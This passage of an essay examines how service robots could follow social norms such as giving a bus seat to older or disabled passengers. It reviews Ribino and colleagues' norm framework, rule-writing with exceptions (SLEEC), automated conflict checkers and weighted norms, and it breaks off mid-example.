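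Even honest efforts to consult people can mislead. People sometimes keep up a norm that many of them dislike because each thinks the others support it, which social scientists call pluralistic ignorance. Older passengers might hate being offered seats, for example, while younger ones suspect this but keep offering because they are afraid of looking rude. A robot that joined in would make a practice neither group wants look more popular than it is. People may also have rejected a norm and still follow it because changing takes effort, which Coggins and Steinert call a path of least resistance. For example, passengers may agree that need matters more than looks and still overlook a young man on dialysis.

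Norms also change, sometimes quickly. When COVID-19 arrived, handshakes went from polite to reckless within weeks. A robot that watches for such changes has trouble telling someone breaking the old norm from someone adopting a new one early, so it may adapt too late or too soon.

The last problem is that robots may change a norm by taking part in it, and the seat norm looks particularly vulnerable. If a robot always gets up first, human passengers may lose the habit, much as Hankyu's passengers reportedly stopped offering once every seat was a priority seat. Older people would then be worse off on every bus without a robot. That is a guess, since nobody has run the experiment, but it would be easy to check by counting how often passengers offer their seats on the same route with and without a robot.

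Coggins and Steinert don't want researchers to give up on norm-compliant robots. They recommend that designers keep the robot's norms up to date and work with the people affected, including marginalised groups. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) object more broadly, seeing no good reason to build machines that reason about ethics at all. They distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home is in such a situation, and its handlers train it to be safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about right and wrong. Lift doors can crush people, so engineers fitted a sensor. Where a machine is too unpredictable for this kind of fix, its makers can restrict where it operates. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would call the result a "safe" robot rather than a "moral"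 one, because people who hear "moral" may think the machine cares about them. They propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

For the bus, this is mostly good advice, since many robots have no reason to sit and can be built without the ability to. The point about wording is also useful, because it is better for a robot to say "This seat is free if you'd like it" than to suggest that it is worried about the passenger's hip.

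The comparison with lift doors works less well on a pavement. Doors can open for every obstacle, but no single response is right for every person a robot meets. The West Hollywood robot stopped, as a safe machine should, and so got in the way. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could fairly answer that the robot was badly designed and that a better one would keep clear of people's paths. Starship presumably made this sort of repair when it changed its software in Pittsburgh. But a designer who makes a robot leave the ramp free has encoded a norm, whether or not the robot can reason about it.

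In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan use Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents to locate the disagreement. Nobody objects to implicit agents, so the dispute is over explicit ones. They think that simple explicit agents, limited to a single domain, are already feasible, and that people agree on enough of ethics to make some of them worth having. They want to judge each kind of machine and each setting separately. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Reiter, Norman and colleagues reviewed ten papers from 2017 to 2024 and found that only Formosa and Ryan's openly advocated developing such machines, while two opposed it and seven took no side.

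### Testing the reply

Arnold and Scheutz (2023) reply to both pairs of critics. They argue that norms shape any interaction between robots and people in a shared space, however explicitly or poorly the robot's software handles them, and that leaving norms out protects no one, because a robot without them is just as vulnerable to error, deception and ill intent. They therefore see the question as how best to uphold the norms.

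The incidents on pavements support the claim that norms are at work even when a robot has been given none, so such a robot is not neutral. The Pittsburgh robot settled in practice who got the ramp without needing a rule about wheelchairs. Roberts and his family gave way to a machine without anyone having decided that they should. In Philadelphia, police told Carolyn Marvin, a retired teacher of 78, to move out of the path of a delivery robot and arrested her when she refused, according to Mediafax's *Pensionară de 78 de ani, încătușată deoarece a blocat un robot*. She was blocking it on purpose to protest the loss of delivery jobs, so her case is weak evidence about ordinary passers-by. Still, she had to yield to the robot, and the police enforced this.

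It doesn't follow that robots should represent norms explicitly. A city can ban robots from its pavements, as Toronto has done since 2021, or restrict them to quieter streets, as San Francisco does. Engineers can give robots a well-chosen fixed behaviour, and companies can send them out at quiet times. None of the incidents compares a robot that reasons about norms with one that has such a fixed behaviour, so they can't show that reasoning would have worked better.

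The reply therefore refutes the claim that designers can avoid taking sides by ignoring norms, but it doesn't refute the case for simple machines in simple settings. An explicit rule about seats is worth writing for a robot that has to sit for stability, looks after a passenger, or travels in a human shape on crowded trains, because its designers can't foresee every carriage it will enter. An explicit rule is also better than behaviour built into the design because passengers can read it and object to it.

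### Who chooses the norm and who can change it

Robohub's *Should a carebot bring an alcoholic a drink?* reports a poll of more than 320 people, whose answers depended on who owned the robot. Ownership is a reasonable guide in a private home. On a bus, however, the owner may be miles away and benefits if the robot keeps its place, while the person left standing has no say. The manufacturer has a similar interest because it has to please the owner.

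Public authorities are better placed to decide, but companies have not always waited for them. In Glendale, California, the robots appeared without warning. "No one asked us for permission", said the councillor Ardy Kassakhian, who had also watched a stand-off between a robot and an elderly person. MyJoyOnline reports that the council was considering a temporary ban while it worked out rules on matters such as accessibility and insurance. In Chicago, the office of Alderman Daniel La Spata surveyed residents about whether two companies should expand in the 1st Ward. Futurism's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry* reports that nearly 83 per cent of roughly 500 responses were strongly against, and that La Spata blocked the expansion. People with strong feelings are most likely to answer such a survey. La Spata's office also asked only whether the robots should come,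 so residents who would accept robots that kept off the ramps could not say so.

The bus operator seems the natural body to set a minimum standard for giving up seats, since it already decides which seats are priority seats. Owners could then make their robots more obliging than the minimum but not less. Older, pregnant and disabled passengers should have more weight in the consultation than their numbers would give them, because a mistake could make them fall but would matter very little to other riders. The operator could ask them about particular behaviours, as the Open Roboethics researchers did, and ask enough of them to get a reliable answer.

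Chicago also has some of what revision requires. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* reports that residents can file complaints about the robots under a separate category on the city's 311 service line, and that the pilot programme will lapse after May 2027 unless the city council acts. Because the programme has an expiry date, someone has to look at the complaints before the robots can carry on. Software makes the rule easy to change. Taiwan's health ministry wanted to reword the priority-seat rule for years before the legislature did it, while Starship altered its robots within about three months. But a company could undo such a change just as fast without telling anyone, so the operator should publish the current rule and the date of each revision.

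The robot should not revise the rule on its own from what it sees. On most of the ordinary rides in the Milan study, nobody offered a seat, so a robot that learned from those rides would learn to stay seated.

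## Writing the norm as a rule: a robot that stands up for an older person

In 2018, Ribino, Lodato and Infantino of Italy's National Research Council turned the seat norm into a rule that a program can execute. In *Handling robot sociality*, they simulated a Nao, a small humanoid robot, going to a post office to post a packet for its owner. If the robot finds a free chair, it sits down to wait for its turn, and if an older person then comes in, it stands up. The researchers published the rule as code, together with the algorithms that apply it, so readers can work out what the robot would do in untested cases.

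### A norm in five parts

The robot keeps a list of facts that it currently takes to be true, which Ribino and colleagues call the state of the world. Each fact applies a predicate (a property or relation that is either true or false) to one or more things, as in `is(person,old)`. Under the framework's closed-world assumption, anything missing from the list counts as false. If the robot hasn't detected a man by the door, it reasons as though he isn't there.

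A social norm in this framework has five parts:

n = ⟨p, qs, ρ, φ, d⟩

| Part | What it specifies | Value in the seat rule |
|---|---|---|
| p, position | Whose behaviour the norm governs | Left empty, so it applies to anyone |
| qs, quality state | The social value behind the norm | Being social |
| ρ | The action or state of affairs in question | Standing up |
| φ | The condition under which the norm applies | An old person is present and the robot is seated |
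| d | Whether ρ is desirable, undesirable or indifferent | Desirable |

The seat rule is the third of the robot's three norms, after greeting people (N1) and apologising for bumping into them (N2). In the code for this rule, N3, the action is `state(standup)` and the condition is:

```
and([is(person,old), state(sitted)])
```

The condition, action and status correspond to the C, A and 𝔻 in the notation of Malle and colleagues. But N3 has nothing like their measure of force, so the robot cannot treat giving up a seat as more important than saying hello. N3 instead has a social value, which connects the norm to the robot's goals.

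The framework has two kinds of goal. An achievement goal, such as posting the packet, is one the robot can finish. It has a trigger condition, a final state and a failure condition. The goal is active while the trigger holds and the final state doesn't, and the robot drops it if the failure condition comes true. A qualitative goal, such as being social, can't be finished. It has a state to move towards and a condition for suspending it, and the robot keeps pursuing it until it suspends or drops the goal. A robot that has given up its seat once still has to be polite afterwards, so Ribino and colleagues needed a goal that stays open and produces smaller, achievable goals as occasions arise.

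### How the robot comes to stand up

The algorithm called "Follow Social Norms" produces those smaller goals. It works like this:

1. Take each qualitative goal in turn and check that it is active.
2. Collect every norm that serves the goal's social value and whose condition is true in the current state of the world.
3. If there is exactly one such norm, turn it into a desired final state. This is ρ for a desirable action, "not ρ" for an undesirable one, and "ρ or not ρ", which is always true, for an indifferent one.
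4. If there are several such norms, join their final states with "and".
5. Create an achievement goal with this final state, copy its trigger and failure conditions from the qualitative goal, and pursue it.
6. Update the state of the world with the final state.

In a short article for ERCIM News, Ribino and Lodato describe the software around the algorithm. They write the goals and norms in AgentSpeak, a language for programming agents in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. A layer of reasoning components selects the robot's tasks, and Python modules carry them out.

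At the start of the post-office scenario, the state of the world contains two facts, `want(be social)` and `want(send,packet)`. The robot plans to go to the post office, sit down, wait, stand up when its turn comes and talk to the clerk. When it sits, `state(sitted)` becomes true. When the older person arrives, `is(person,old)` is added to the state. Both parts of N3's condition now hold, so the algorithm makes standing up the desired final state, and the robot moves "stand up" ahead of "wait" in its plan. The person says "Thanks", and the robot remains standing until its turn.

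In another run, the robot bumps into somebody on the way and apologises under N2, then sits down and later gets up for an older person under N3. Nobody had to write a plan for that combination, which is the main advantage of the approach. N3 does tie an action to a condition, so Ribino and colleagues overstate slightly when they say that they do not implement if–then rules. But a designer has to write the norm only once, and the program fits the action into whatever the robot is doing at the time.

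Ribino and colleagues built a graphical interface for entering events by hand, including bumps, meetings and free chairs. The simulated robot took each event as a fact, so it did not have to recognise an older person. The scenarios therefore test whether the robot draws the right conclusion from correct information, but they don't test its perception. Since no members of the public took part, they also can't show whether anybody would like being treated this way.

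### Two norms that disagree

Suppose that the robot travels by bus and is likely to topple over when it stands. A designer might sensibly add a fourth norm, that standing up is undesirable while the bus is moving. An older passenger gets on and the bus pulls away before anyone has sat down. Both norms apply, both serve the value of being social, and step 4 joins their final states:

standup ∧ ¬standup

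A robot cannot be standing and not standing at once, so the goal's final state is never true and the robot can never achieve it. Under the framework's definitions, the goal is therefore active for as long as its trigger holds, and it ends only if its failure condition comes true. The algorithm copied that condition, `¬ want(be social)`, from the qualitative goal, so the robot would have to stop wanting to be social. Until then, its behavior depends on how the program handles a goal for which no plan exists, which the algorithm does not specify.

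The logic behind the desirability operators doesn't allow something to be both desirable and undesirable at the same time, but the algorithm has no step that checks for this. An earlier framework from the same group did have one. *Run-time Injection of Norms in Simulated Smart Environments* (Ribino, Lodato and colleagues, 2016) simulated a care home where one norm let guests who had exercised eat lunch early, and a later norm barred diabetic guests from lunch until they had taken insulin. When a diabetic guest came to the restaurant after exercising but before taking insulin, the system alerted the manager. If the manager did nothing, the system kept the newer norm and the guest had to wait.

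That outcome was safe only because somebody had entered the insulin norm second. In the opposite order, the system would have let the guest eat. Keeping the newest norm is better than leaving the robot with an impossible goal, but when a norm was entered has nothing to do with how much harm breaking it would cause. Ribino and Lodato (2019), in *A Norm Compliance Approach for Open and Goal-Directed Intelligent Systems*, later added ways to recover when a change of norms causes trouble.

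### A robot that stops being polite

The framework's other algorithm, "Evaluate Expectations", determines how long the robot keeps following its norms. Following a norm creates an expectation with a time limit. After greeting someone, the robot expects a greeting back, and after helping someone, it expects thanks. Each time the limit passes without the expected response, the program subtracts one from a satisfaction threshold. When the threshold reaches zero, the robot drops the whole qualitative goal and every norm that serves it. Ribino and colleagues give the example of a robot that might stop apologising for bumping into people after enough of its polite acts go unanswered.

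The design draws on the empirical and normative expectations in Bicchieri's definition, but one older woman's thanks, or lack of them, are poor evidence for either, because the norm depends on what passengers in general do and demand. She may approve of the practice but be too out of breath to speak, or she may not have realised that the robot got up for her.

People also thank each other less often than one might suppose. Floyd, Rossi and colleagues (2018), in *Universals and cultural diversity in the expression of gratitude*, recorded everyday conversation in eight languages and found 928 requests that the other person fulfilled. Only 5.5 per cent of these were followed by any sign of appreciation, even counting a nod or a word like "sweet". English speakers showed appreciation most often, at 14.5 per cent, and Italian speakers did so about one time in seven. Speakers of Cha'palaa, a language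 of Ecuador that has no conventional way to say "thank you", never did so in 96 cases. These were mostly friends, relatives and neighbours, and strangers on a bus probably thank each other more. But the robot would need them to do so nearly every time, because the algorithm subtracts a point for each failure and never adds one back. If a robot started with a threshold of ten and nine out of ten people thanked it, it would still stop acting politely after about a hundred good deeds.

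Many people also ignore robots. Carlucci, Nardi and colleagues, in *Explicit Representation of Social Norms for Social Robots*, had a robot ask passers-by in a university department to load paper onto it and open a door. In 42 per cent of 70 runs, the person did not answer. The robot had a norm of thanking anyone who helped, but it did not keep track of how people treated it.

Being thanked doesn't prove that the offer was welcome. A 56-year-old quoted in *Ageist Communication Experienced by Middle-Aged and Older Canadians* was taken aback when people on the bus began offering their seats, and felt old, but said thank you anyway. Ribino and colleagues' robot would have counted that as a success. Read literally, their definition also creates an expectation whenever the norm's action is true in the state of the world, so even a robot that stood up because its turn had come would wait to be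 thanked.

This mechanism is worth keeping for some norms, such as greetings. If nobody in a building returns the robot's greetings, people there may well find them a nuisance, and the robot could reasonably greet less. But the next person who needs a seat is usually not the one who failed to say thanks last time. If the robot's commitment has lapsed, a man with a bad hip has to stand because other passengers didn't thank it. The duty to give frail people a seat should not lapse in this way, and the five-part norm makes this easy to fix. A designer can put a different social value, such as protecting frail people, in the second slot of N3, and give the matching qualitative goal a failure condition that only the bus operator can trigger. The robot's commitment to greeting people could then lapse while the seat rule stays in force. If the robot needs feedback on its offers, whether the person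 sat down is a better measure than whether they said thanks.

### Rewriting the condition

N3 also has a simpler problem. Ribino and colleagues state the norm in English as applying "if an elderly person is standing up", but the coded condition appears to test only that an old person is present and that the robot is seated, not that the person is standing. A program that reasons by logic applies the condition as written, even if it contains mistakes.

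Wording also matters for newer robots. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *NormAct* that planners built on multimodal language models followed a norm more often when the prompt stated the specific rule. Such models have also learned the custom from sources other than the prompt, and might follow it instead of the stated rule. The benchmark *LUDIUS* (2026) reverses a household rule about serving elders before children to test whether a model follows the rule it was given. A logical program has no learned custom to fall back on, so its designer has to find the gaps in the rule by trying cases.

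Suppose a woman of 80 enters the post office and takes the empty chair beside the robot. Under N3 the robot stands up, to nobody's benefit. It would do the same for an elderly clerk sitting behind the counter. Version 1 restores the missing requirement:

```
IF   the robot is seated
AND  X is old
AND  X is standing
THEN stand up
```

The X matters as much as the new line because it has to refer to the same person throughout the rule. In N3, `person` doesn't refer to anyone in particular. If a designer had only added "a person is standing" to the condition, an old man sitting in a chair and a teenager standing up would together have satisfied it.

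Version 1 fails when a man of 75 stands by the door reading a poster while three chairs are empty. Some people stand by choice even when there is plenty of room. Berkovich, Lu and colleagues (2013), in *Observed Customer Seating and Standing Behaviours and Seat Preferences Onboard Subway Cars*, found that in New York subway cars with fewer than 40 per cent of the seats taken, standing passengers still made up 2 per cent of the total. They suggest that these passengers may be getting off soon or holding on to luggage. Version 2 therefore checks for other seats:

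```
IF   the robot is seated
AND  X is old
AND  X is standing
AND  there is no free seat that X can safely reach
THEN stand up
```

In the simulation, the robot could already be told that a chair was free, and it used this information to decide whether to sit down, but N3 did not depend on it. The word "safely" is included because someone who can barely stand might fall on the way to a free seat at the far end of a moving bus.

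Depending on the line of Version 2, the closed-world assumption can make the robot give up its seat unnecessarily or keep it when it should stand. If the robot can't see the back of the bus, it has no record of a free seat there, so it assumes there is none and gets up. This mistake does almost no harm. But if a tall passenger blocks its view of X, it has no record of X standing, so it assumes X isn't standing and keeps the seat, which could lead to X falling. A designer should therefore check what the robot will do when each predicate is unrecorded, and make it look around before it acts on a missing record that could lead to harm.

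Misspellings are dangerous for the same reason. In one of the four scenarios, Ribino and colleagues print N3's condition with `state(sitting)` instead of `state(sitted)`. This is probably a slip in the text, but a running program would treat the two as different facts. If the robot recorded one and the rule tested for the other, the condition would always be false, and the robot would stay seated in front of every older customer without producing an error message.

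Next, a woman of 30 comes in on crutches and finds every chair taken. Version 2 keeps the robot in its seat because she isn't old. A robot hardly needs the chair itself, so Version 3 drops age from the condition:

```
IF   the robot is seated
AND  X is standing and might like to sit
AND  there is no free seat that X can safely reach
AND  X has not declined the seat and is not about to leave
THEN give up the seat to X,
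     starting with whoever seems to need it most
```

The robot now uses age and crutches only to help decide whom to approach first. Misjudging someone's age is therefore less serious, since it changes the order of the offers but not whether the robot makes one. The line about declining stops the robot from pestering someone who is happy to stand. The closed-world assumption needs attention here too, because if the robot fails to record a refusal, it will conclude that there wasn't one and ask again.

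Version 3 still goes wrong when the robot is on its feet. It walks into the post office and sees one free chair, with a man on crutches making his way towards it. No version so far applies, because all of them begin with a seated robot. The robot takes the chair. Now it is seated and the man is standing, so the rule applies and the robot gives the chair back. The man gets his seat in the end, after a robot has beaten him to it and made a show of its manners. N3 has the same flaw if an older person is already in the room when the robot arrives. Version 4 covers taking a seat as well as keeping one:

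```
IF   the robot is in a seat or about to take one
AND  X is standing and might like to sit there
AND  there is no other free seat that X can safely reach
AND  X has not declined the seat and is not about to leave
THEN leave the seat to X,
     starting with whoever seems to need it most
```

Further cases would break this version too. For example, a robot that would topple over if it stood on a moving bus should sometimes stay seated. A designer could add a line to the rule for each exception, but the rule would eventually become too hard to read. Languages that let designers list exceptions separately avoid this problem.

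### What giving up a seat consists of

N3's action is `state(standup)`, so the robot fulfils the norm as soon as it is standing. The framework would record a success even if the robot blocked the chair by standing in front of it, or if a teenager took the seat before the older person reached it.

An achievement goal can describe the intended result more accurately:

| Part of the goal | For the seat norm |
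|---|---|
| Trigger | The condition of Version 4 holds for X |
| Final state | X is sitting, or X has declined |
| Failure condition | X has left, or somebody else has taken the seat |

This goal is harder to achieve than standing up because it depends on other people. It also requires changing the last step of "Follow Social Norms", where the algorithm writes the desired final state into the state of the world after pursuing the goal, without a separate check. That may be enough for the robot's own posture, but the robot has to observe whether X has sat down.

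The robot can reach the final state in five steps:

1. Ask while still seated. The robot turns to X and says something like "Would you like to sit here?" Staying put keeps the seat from anyone else while X thinks about it.
2. Stand up once X has accepted and is close by. Berkovich and colleagues note that subway passengers who change seats risk losing the new one on the way, and an unsteady person takes longer than most.
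3. Move clear, on the side away from X. The robot should keep out of the wheelchair bay and the doorway. In New York, passengers who stood strongly preferred the space by the doors, so a robot there would add to the worst of the crowding.
4. Hold the seat until X is in it. If someone else is about to sit down, the robot can say once that it has offered the seat to X. It shouldn't argue or block the way, because the newcomer may have a need that it can't see.
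5. Check what happened, and if somebody else did take the seat, help X find another.

Most of this is unnecessary when the robot is about to take a free chair, because it can stay standing and keep out of the way.

A refusal ends the goal for X, but designers have to decide what the robot should learn from it. Chasteen, Saleem and Horhota (2023), in *Reactions to Perpetrators of Benevolent Ageism*, asked people to judge a young adult who gave unwanted help to someone of 62 or 82. Participants thought the helper would be less likely to offer such help again if the older person politely refused. A robot on a bus should learn only not to ask the same person again on that journey, and should be as ready as before to ask the next one. In Ribino and colleagues' framework, a refusal without a "thank you" would presumably bring the robot a step closer to dropping politeness.

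It can also be hard to tell whether someone has refused. In Iran, the etiquette known as *taarof* often calls for people to decline an offer at first and for the other person to repeat it. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on role-play scenarios involving *taarof*. When the etiquette called for a ritual response, no model prompted in English answered appropriately more than 42 per cent of the time, compared with 81.8 per cent for native Persian speakers. Prompting in Persian helped every model and raised one from 36.6 to 68.6 per cent. Newer models may well do better, but a fixed rule that treats every "no" as final would still fail a passenger who was waiting to be asked again.

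Having the robot always insist would be wrong too. Even in Iran, some offers call for a direct answer, and elsewhere a robot that keeps asking annoys people. The bus operator could set the number of offers after asking local passengers. If X says no and nobody else wants the seat, the robot can also do something a tired human passenger would be reluctant to do: stand up anyway, provided it can stand safely, and leave the seat empty beside X. X can then stay standing if the refusal was sincere, or sit down a minute later without saying anything if it was only polite.

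## Adding exceptions and settling conflicts between norms

A robot that followed Version 4 of the seat rule exactly would get up even while the bus was braking hard or its frail owner was leaning on its arm. The rule needs exceptions for such cases, and designers need a way to decide which exception takes priority when two apply at once. Even a rule with good exceptions can conflict with an equally reasonable rule, and then the robot has to break one of them or find a way to avoid the conflict.

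### From a principle to an "unless" clause

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, set out a procedure for writing rules with exceptions. They call the norms involved SLEEC norms, short for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Their example is a robot that helps someone get dressed at home. It understands speech, watches for signs of distress and can open and close the curtains. A team that includes users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers works through five stages:

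1. List the principles that matter in this setting. For the dressing robot they include respecting the user's autonomy, protecting privacy and avoiding harm.
2. Tie each principle to something the robot can do. "Autonomy" is too abstract to execute, so the team picks a stand-in for it, such as obeying the user's instructions. This produces a first rule: when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them.
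3. Look for ways in which the rule could damage another principle. If the user is undressed, people outside can see in, so the rule threatens privacy.
4. Decide which principle matters more in that situation and write the answer as an "unless" clause. The robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and explains why.
5. Record how the new rule affects each principle, then look for fresh problems. The clause protects privacy but overrides the user's wishes, which could upset them badly. The team therefore adds another clause: unless the user is highly distressed, in which case the robot opens the curtains after all.

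Because no list of exceptions is ever complete, the team repeats the last three stages until adding clauses no longer makes it more confident in the rule. Townsend and colleagues offer this as a proof of concept and accept that some conflicts between principles may have no solution. The procedure requires the team to write down what each clause sacrifices, but not to look for a better action. For example, a robot that could hand the user a dressing gown would rarely need either clause.

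The same stages produce at least three exceptions to the seat rule:

| Circumstance | What could go wrong | What the robot should do instead |
|---|---|---|
| The bus is braking hard | The robot could fall on someone, and an offer could make an unsteady person let go of the pole | Keep still, and make the offer once the bus is steady |
| The robot is steadying its user | The user could fall | Keep hold of the user and ask another passenger to offer a seat |
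| The person has declined | The robot would be overriding the person's own choice | Leave the person alone |

Rules of this kind are defeasible, which means that new information can overturn their conclusions. The robot may conclude that it should offer its seat, then withdraw that conclusion when it learns that the bus is braking. Classical logic doesn't allow this, because a new fact can never remove a conclusion that already follows.

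Philosophers distinguish two ways of defeating a reason. A rebutting defeater is a reason against the conclusion. For example, hard braking is a reason for a robot not to offer its seat to a standing woman, but she still needs a seat, so the robot should make the offer when the braking stops. An undercutting defeater removes the connection between the reason and the conclusion. If a man says that he would rather stand, his age is no longer a reason to offer him the seat, and the robot does not have to offer it later. If a designer treats both kinds of defeater as plain exceptions, the robot will probably fail to offer the woman the seat after the braking stops.

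### Writing the exceptions down

Researchers have since turned these rules into a small programming language. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes its current form. A rule has the pattern "when something happens, then respond within a certain time, unless a condition holds". Event names begin with a capital letter, while names of measures, which are facts the robot can look up at any moment, begin with a lowercase letter. An "unless" clause may name a different response. If it names none, the rule lapses when the condition holds. When the conditions of several "unless" clauses hold at once, the last of those clauses applies.

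A first attempt at the seat rule might look like this:

```
Seat1  when SeatWanted then OfferSeat within 1 minutes
       unless personDeclined
       unless steadyingUser then AskNeighbour
       unless busBraking then HoldStill
```

This version contains two mistakes. Suppose a man has declined the seat while the robot is steadying its owner. The last clause that holds is `steadyingUser`, so the robot asks the other passengers to stand up for a man who has just said that he doesn't want to sit. Swapping the first two exceptions cures this. The other mistake concerns the woman who gets on as the bus brakes. The robot holds still, and with that it has done everything the rule requires. Nothing prompts it to make the offer afterwards, so it needs another rule:

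```
Seat1  when SeatWanted then OfferSeat within 1 minutes
       unless steadyingUser then AskNeighbour
       unless personDeclined
       unless busBraking then HoldStill

Seat2  when BusSteady and seatStillWanted
       then OfferSeat within 1 minutes
       unless steadyingUser then AskNeighbour
       unless personDeclined
```

Some earlier translations of SLEEC rules into logic also had trouble with the order of the clauses, because they treated "unless" as a kind of "or". This works for a rule with one exception, but the curtain rule has two. It becomes "the robot opens the curtains, or the user is undressed, or the user is distressed", which is true if any one of the three is true and no longer shows that distress overrides undress. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) points out the inconsistency and restores the order by nesting each exception inside the previous one. Translating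 the rules into logic is still useful, because a robot can then work out its obligations from what it observes. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) shows how to do this with ordinary logic programming, without a special logic of duties.

### Checking the rules against each other

Reading two rules side by side is often not enough to find a conflict between them. Calinescu and colleagues give an example from a home-care robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Under one rule, the robot must call the emergency services within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Under another, it must call them within four minutes if it finds the user on the floor, but must not call for four minutes if the user doesn't agree. Each rule makes sense on its own, but they conflict if the robot finds the user on the floor, the user refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes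 off a minute later. The robot must then call within three minutes of finding the user, but must not call until four minutes have passed.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, so that it can't cover the whole of a two-minute deadline. This removes the contradiction, but after one minute the rules no longer stop the robot from calling for help against the user's wishes, even when there is no fire. An exception for smoke alarms would have kept the user's refusal in force for the full four minutes.

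The rule about falls also kept the robot from calling an ambulance for an unconscious person, who can't consent. The repair limits the ban on calling without consent to responsive users, so the robot now has to ask "Are you okay?" and notice whether the user answers.

Two sets of tools look for such faults automatically. SLEEC-TK translates the rules into a notation for timed sequences of events. A model checker, which is a program that explores every possible sequence, then compares the rules two at a time. LEGOS-SLEEC translates the whole set into logic at once and gives it to a solver, which searches for a course of events that meets stated conditions. The conditions depend on the fault:

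- For a conflict, the solver looks for a situation in which one rule requires an action by a deadline and other rules forbid it for all of that time.
- For a redundant rule, it looks for a way to break that rule while obeying all the others. If there is none, the others already imply it.
- For a gap, the designers describe something that should never happen, and the solver looks for a way in which it could happen without breaking any rule.
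- For excessive strictness, the designers describe something the robot must be able to do. If no course of events that obeys the rules includes it, the rules are too strict.

The dressing robot's rules include a simple case of redundancy. One rule requires it to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request. Two others require it to send a signal when it receives a request and to open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal. The 30-minute rule adds nothing, and it could do harm later if somebody changed one of the other rules and forgot about this one.

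*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) separates conflicts that arise whenever a rule applies from those that arise only in some situations. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) advises designers to start by repairing the first kind and to leave redundancies until last, because they are the least serious. Conflicts that depend on the situation are the hardest for people to spot. One example in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) arises only when a user asks a robot to stop monitoring their vital signs, the medical risk is high, the user wants privacy, and the user hasn't agreed to let the robot call for help.

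Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, tested LEGOS-SLEEC on nine systems, among them care robots, a self-driving car and a drone that looks for diseased trees. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules for these systems and reviewed them by hand. The tool then checked each set in under a minute, and the people who had written the rules judged whether the faults it reported were real:

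| Fault | Real | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict whenever the rule comes into play | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict in some situations | 20 | 0 |
| Redundant rule | 8 | 0 |
| Rules too strict | 2 | 0 |
| Gap that allows unwanted behaviour | 38 | 6 |

The 20 conflicts matter most because careful people had already read these rules together and missed them. Each conflict depended on only two or three of the 20 to 33 facts that the system could look up, so a reader would have had to imagine the right combination to notice it. The gaps also matter because all nine systems had them. When the writers repaired faults, 60 per cent of their changes added a rule and 10 per cent removed one, so rule sets tend to grow as people check them.

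The rule writers were co-authors of the paper, although Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the people who built the tool. No comparison group worked without the tool, so the figures don't show how much faster or better it makes the work. The tool also misses some conflicts that build up indirectly over several steps, so a clean report is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that the rules are free of conflicts. Lawyers and ethicists find the raw output of such checkers hard to interpret, and *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) uses language models to explain the conflicts to them.

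A robot may not follow its rules even if they are consistent, so designers can also check a model of the robot against them. In the home-care example, engineers had let the robot finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. The checker produced a sequence in which the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients for a meal, and the call for help came more than four minutes later.

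On the bus, a checker would soon find trouble if the owner's family added a rule of their own:

```
Owner1  when OwnerBoards then not OfferSeat within 10 minutes
```

If an older woman needs a seat two minutes after the owner gets on, `Seat1` requires an offer within a minute, but `Owner1` forbids one for another eight minutes. The checker can report the clash and the situation that causes it, but it can't determine whether the woman or the owner should sit, because neither rule records how important it is.

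### Giving norms a strength

Malle and colleagues supply the missing quantity in their 2019 paper, which rates the demand behind a norm from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the action is prohibited, 0.5 that it is optional and 1 that it is prescribed. Doubling the value and subtracting 1 gives the later scale from −1 to +1. Ordinary English has words for the points in between, such as "suggested" and "required", or "frowned upon" and "forbidden". In preliminary research, Malle and colleagues found that people largely agree on how to rank such terms.

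Each value also comes with an interval that expresses uncertainty. In a survey, the demand to offer an older passenger a seat might score 0.8, with an interval from 0.7 to 0.9. Malle and colleagues mention a proposal that derives this interval from the norm's prevalence. That is simple, but an interval can be wide for two reasons. The designers may have asked too few people, in which case they can ask more. Or the community may be split between people who think the offer compulsory and those who think it merely kind, in which case asking more people will not narrow the interval.

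When norms conflict, the robot tries to keep the total cost of its violations as low as possible. Malle and colleagues describe an algorithm that does this within a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of making decisions step by step under uncertainty. The model consists of:

- the states that the world can be in, such as who is sitting and who is standing
- the actions available in each state
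- the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state, which depends only on the present state and the action, not on how things got there
- the cost of each step

The robot looks for a policy, a choice of action for every state, with the lowest expected total cost. If w is the weight of a norm and v is 1 in any minute in which the robot violates that norm and 0 otherwise, the total is

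cost = expected value of Σ (over minutes) Σ (over norms) w · v

Violating a strong norm therefore costs more than violating a weak one, and a long violation costs more than a short one.

### The injured owner

The numbers in this example are invented. A robot on a bus has sat down in the last free seat to keep it for its owner, who has an ankle in plaster and is making his way from the door. A woman of about 80 is standing next to the robot. She and the owner will each be on the bus for ten minutes, and nobody else has offered either of them a seat.

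Two norms apply. The first, with a demand of 0.85, is that an assistant should keep a seat for the injured person it looks after. The second, with a demand of 0.80, is that a seat should go to an older person who has to stand. One simple way to turn demand into a weight is to double its distance from 0.5, the "optional" point. This gives weights of 0.70 and 0.60 per minute.

| Choice | Who stands | Cost |
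|---|---|---|
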